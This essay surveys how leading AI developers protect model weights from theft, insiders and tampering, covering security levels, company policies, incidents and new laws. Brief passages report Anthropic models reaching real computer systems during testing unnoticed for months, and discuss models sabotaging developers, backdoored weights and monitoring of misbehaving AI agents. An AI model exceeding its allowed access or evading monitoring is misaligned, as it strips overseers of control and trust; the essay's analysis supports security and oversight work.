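| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Security good enough to prevent theft | "A motivated non-state actor" |

Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. These recommendations are for the whole field, so they don't show which level Google has reached. The boldest claim came from xAI, which said its security was already sufficient but published no test to support this. For its most dangerous category of model, Meta promised protection only as far as it was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Under that wording, a company could skip SL5 altogether, because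 cost is the main obstacle to reaching it.

OpenAI's framework is unusual in covering models that the company uses only internally. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, needs extra safeguards during development. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that details of the extra security are vague or missing, and that some internal models may never undergo the tests that would show they had crossed the threshold. For example, a small team might remove a released model's safeguards for an experiment and never submit the new version for evaluation. The essay recommends that companies list all such models, screen them automatically, and protect any that are riskier than their best public model against at least OC4 attackers.

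### How Anthropic treats states and insiders

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 protections, which are meant to stop attacks by criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most employees, as well as by states that attack many targets with standard methods. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes from ASL-3's scope states that target the company specifically, for instance with new techniques or through a recruited employee.

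Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic also widened an exclusion for insiders from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to every insider compromised by a state and every "sophisticated" insider. "Sophisticated" here refers to access more than skill. An employee counts as sophisticated if she has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, so the exclusion covers the people best placed to steal them.

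The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the reasons. The company had adopted ASL-3 mainly because a model might help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. That danger depends on many people having an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause that. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For risks from automated AI research, it worried more about a model sabotaging the company from within than about theft.

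The reasoning is fairly sound for the weapons risk, since a terrorist group would probably find it easier to trick a chatbot than to recruit an engineer. It is much weaker for a rival state that wants the model for its own use, which needs only one willing employee. The exclusion also means a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which RAND defines as likely to stop insiders.

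The company may still defend against attackers that its security promises exclude. Anthropic (2026) still lists planned controls on its policy page, first published in October 2024. They include temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, fake model weights as bait for intruders, and regular sweeps of its premises for listening devices. All three would help against a dishonest engineer.

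Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company promised to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections and separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which explains the rewrite, that some later safeguards, such as high robustness against misuse by state-level actors, would "likely be difficult or impossible for Anthropic to accomplish unilaterally".

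Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter than its own plans. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) calls for security roughly in line with SL4 once models can greatly help expert teams make new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. For models that can automate AI research, it also calls for controls that limit what every insider can do, "up to and including the company's CEO". These controls would cover executives who can override security, which is a gap in RAND's scale. But Anthropic says it can't commit to these measures unless its competitors do the same.

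For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic wants developers to show that even users backed by top-tier states won't become much more able to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights, and it suggests SL4 for this. But RAND designed SL4 to stop a leading state's standard operations, and such a model would surely be a top priority. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI developers need to get right, argued for SL5 or higher once AI speeds up AI research more than fivefold, which fits RAND's definitions better.

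### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with some passages removed. It must get a full outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the cuts are so large that readers can't judge the company's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also ask for a review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish their criticisms but not the company's secrets.

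About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover whether the security works, so a company could pass by publishing every report on time even if a competent spy could steal its model weights.

At least 200 Anthropic employees see the company's complete risk report. Until July 2026 the policy required Anthropic to show it to all staff with regular clearance, but the company narrowed the group because some of the information was too sensitive to share that widely. The change probably reduces leaks, but it also means fewer people could notice if the public version were misleading.

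Incidents provide some independent evidence of how well the defences work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. This may be the same lapse reporters described in April. Anthropic learned of the route from an outside tip, closed it the same day, and said that nobody had taken any weights.

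In the other case, Anthropic models reached real computer systems during testing. The earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to the company's account, cited in a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began searching its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In both cases, the company's monitoring missed a problem until outside news prompted the company to look. Two cases are too few to establish a detection rate, but they suggest that such monitoring may struggle to catch a spy who tries to hide.

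*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that report by the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that the company's later review of recorded activity did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company had extended this review to most other internal use of its most capable agents by the end of August.

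These details are public because Anthropic discloses more than most developers, so they don't show that its security is worse.

### Where the estimates of SL3 come from

In a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade gave an "informed guess" that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. Until 2022 he had been one of two part-time members of Anthropic's security team, which he said had since grown to a few dozen people. He had spoken with RAND's researchers but hadn't audited any company.

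*Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, citing known lapses and the companies' own documents. A lapse is weak evidence for a particular level, because a company can misconfigure a website and still have excellent defences around its model weights. The essay also mentions measures at Anthropic that meet or come close to SL4. Anthropic's computers run only approved programs, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but through the network rather than the hardware that SL4 requires.

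Both estimates are educated guesses, but they are more believable than a claim of SL4 would be, because no company has published evidence that its defences held against a realistic simulation of a state attack. Even SL3 may be too high a rating for a company whose promise of protection does not cover some insiders.

### How far away are SL4 and SL5?

SL4 mainly adds defences that still hold when an intruder controls a server, and SL5 adds complete isolation for weights that are not serving customers. Ladish cited RAND's suggestion that the research needed for SL5 could take up to five years, or until 2029 counting from 2024. He guessed that the work would take about a third of an AI company's budget.

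Anthropic's experience suggests that it is still uncertain how long extreme security would take to achieve and how much it would slow work down. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a trial of working under such security, including isolated networks. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years and moved people to more ordinary improvements. By October it had built small trial environments to measure the slowdown, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun installing them, but it had put off the matching physical security, which matters a great deal for SL5.

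A second project guards against an intruder swapping the model after training. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a specific set of weights, and it now signs all the text its models exchange internally. The system has caught one harmless fault. Like a file hash, it can't detect a backdoor already in the approved weights.

Anthropic graded both projects itself and judged them broadly successful. The SL5 Task Force, an independent group, is drafting a public standard for SL5 that outsiders could use to test a company.

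Anthropic (2026) aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security upgrades by 1 July 2027, and to have AI search records of all critical development work for signs of misbehaving insiders, human or AI, by 1 January. It also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If they do, and the upgrades finish on schedule, the models will arrive several months before the upgrades meant to protect them are finished.

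### What the law requires

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Theft and tampering | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is binding; following the code is one way to comply | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure; reports of serious breaches | Background checks, training, checks for tampered data |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published plan for protecting unreleased weights | The plan must cover internal as well as external threats |
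| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A published plan similar to California's | Covered through the plan |
| US defence act for 2026, section 1513 | Directs the Pentagon to write requirements for suppliers | Requirements must address theft, tampering and data poisoning | Requirements must address insider threats |

The European rules go furthest. They apply to the most powerful general-purpose models, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of these. A developer that signs the code of practice must name the attackers it intends to stop, including both outsiders without state backing and insiders. An earlier draft of the code specified SL3. The final code requires background checks on anyone who could read or alter unreleased weights. It also requires developers to report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, to the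 EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer can satisfy the code without planning for state attackers if it can justify leaving them out.

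California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by promising little and keeping that promise. Companies also have a reason to promise less, because one that promised SL4 and missed it could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

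SB 53's reporting duty also has a large gap. A developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the theft or alteration of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model, the developer might never have to tell California. The state keeps the reports it receives confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries.

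New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeated violation can cost up to $3 million. The defence act affects only companies that sell AI to the Pentagon, and only once the Pentagon writes the requirements into its contracts. It could still change security practice more than the state laws, because a company that builds stronger security for one large customer may use it for all its models.

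On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. An outside auditor could fill the largest gap in the current rules if it tests whether defences work, rather than only confirming that the company has a policy.

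### The case for government help

AI developers face attackers backed by intelligence services, but the developers can't read intercepted messages or investigate a foreign recruiter. Gekker and colleagues argue that governments should share what they know and pay for protection that no company could justify commercially. Their experts ranked joint investment by government and industry sixth in importance, and ways of auditing AI companies seventh. They ranked common specifications for top-level red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, second for cost-effectiveness. Irregular, which employs three of the paper's authors, sells auditing and red-teaming, so RAND asked the reviewers to look for bias.

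Banerjee and Aarne propose that teams from US intelligence agencies try to break into AI developers' systems while private specialists try to poison their models. Such an exercise would be a much better test than any written framework of whether a company could withstand OC4 or OC5 attackers. They also want NIST to write voluntary guidance against tampering, the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where developers and agencies exchange warnings, and government research agencies to fund better ways of detecting corrupted models.

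Ladish thinks companies have enough reason to reach SL3, and some of them SL4, but not SL5, because a company that pays for SL5 falls behind competitors that don't. Public money, or a rule that applied to every developer, would reduce that disadvantage.

### What government help would cost

Secrecy is the most immediate drawback. If an intelligence agency found that it could steal a company's weights in a week, it would probably classify the result. Customers, most of the company's staff and the public would then know less than they do from today's redacted reports. A government could publish a grade without the details, but outsiders could not check it.

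Government help also gives the government influence over developers. An agency that vets a company's staff can keep out people it dislikes, and one that tests the company's defences learns where they are weakest. The government already has considerable power over developers. In June 2026, for example, an export order led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide. Close cooperation could also give a few officials and executives joint control of a very powerful model, with few others able to see how they use it. Controls that apply even to the chief executive would not protect against this unless they also covered the officials.

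Governments also lose secrets. Ladish recalls that Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter through its less secure suppliers, and took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office. Those records included forms on which applicants for security clearance had listed their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. A similar database on AI researchers would be very useful to any intelligence service trying to recruit one. An agency could limit the damage by keeping only its decision on each applicant and deleting the applicant's answers.

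Security clearances and compartments slow research, which is easier to accept for a few people who handle model weights than for a whole company.

### Is a short lead worth protecting?

Some people doubt that the most expensive protection is worth buying. Anyone can download an open model, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the leading ones by about three months on average. If that gap holds, a stolen model will soon have a free equivalent.

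Ladish's guess about the cost makes the argument stronger. Suppose a developer's computing budget triples every year, and it moves a third of that budget into security. It then has the computing power it would otherwise have had

log 1.5 / log 3 ≈ 0.37 years

earlier, so it falls about four and a half months behind. On these figures, the developer would give up more than its whole lead to protect it. But if good basic security takes 5 per cent of the budget, the delay is only about 17 days, so the argument counts against SL5 much more than against hardware keys and patching.

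The EU code reflects a version of this argument, exempting a model from its security commitments if a more capable one is already available to download.

One reply is that the gap between public models understates what a thief could gain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for about six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. If an open model matched such a system three months after its announcement, a thief who stole the system on its first day of internal use would have a lead of about four and a half months. In that time, the thief could find and store many zero-days, which would stay useful after the open model appeared. A lead of a few months could also become far more valuable if AI begins to speed up AI research.

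The gap between the leading models and open-weight ones may also widen. Companies that publish their weights could stop when the models become more dangerous or more profitable, and open-weight developers may be catching up partly through distillation, which leading developers are trying to block. A developer that waits to see whether its lead grows can't then reach SL5 in a few weeks, so there is a good case for funding the research now and postponing the most disruptive measures. Protection against tampering is worth having whatever the lead, because a backdoor in a widely used model harms its users even if a rival gives away an equally capable one.
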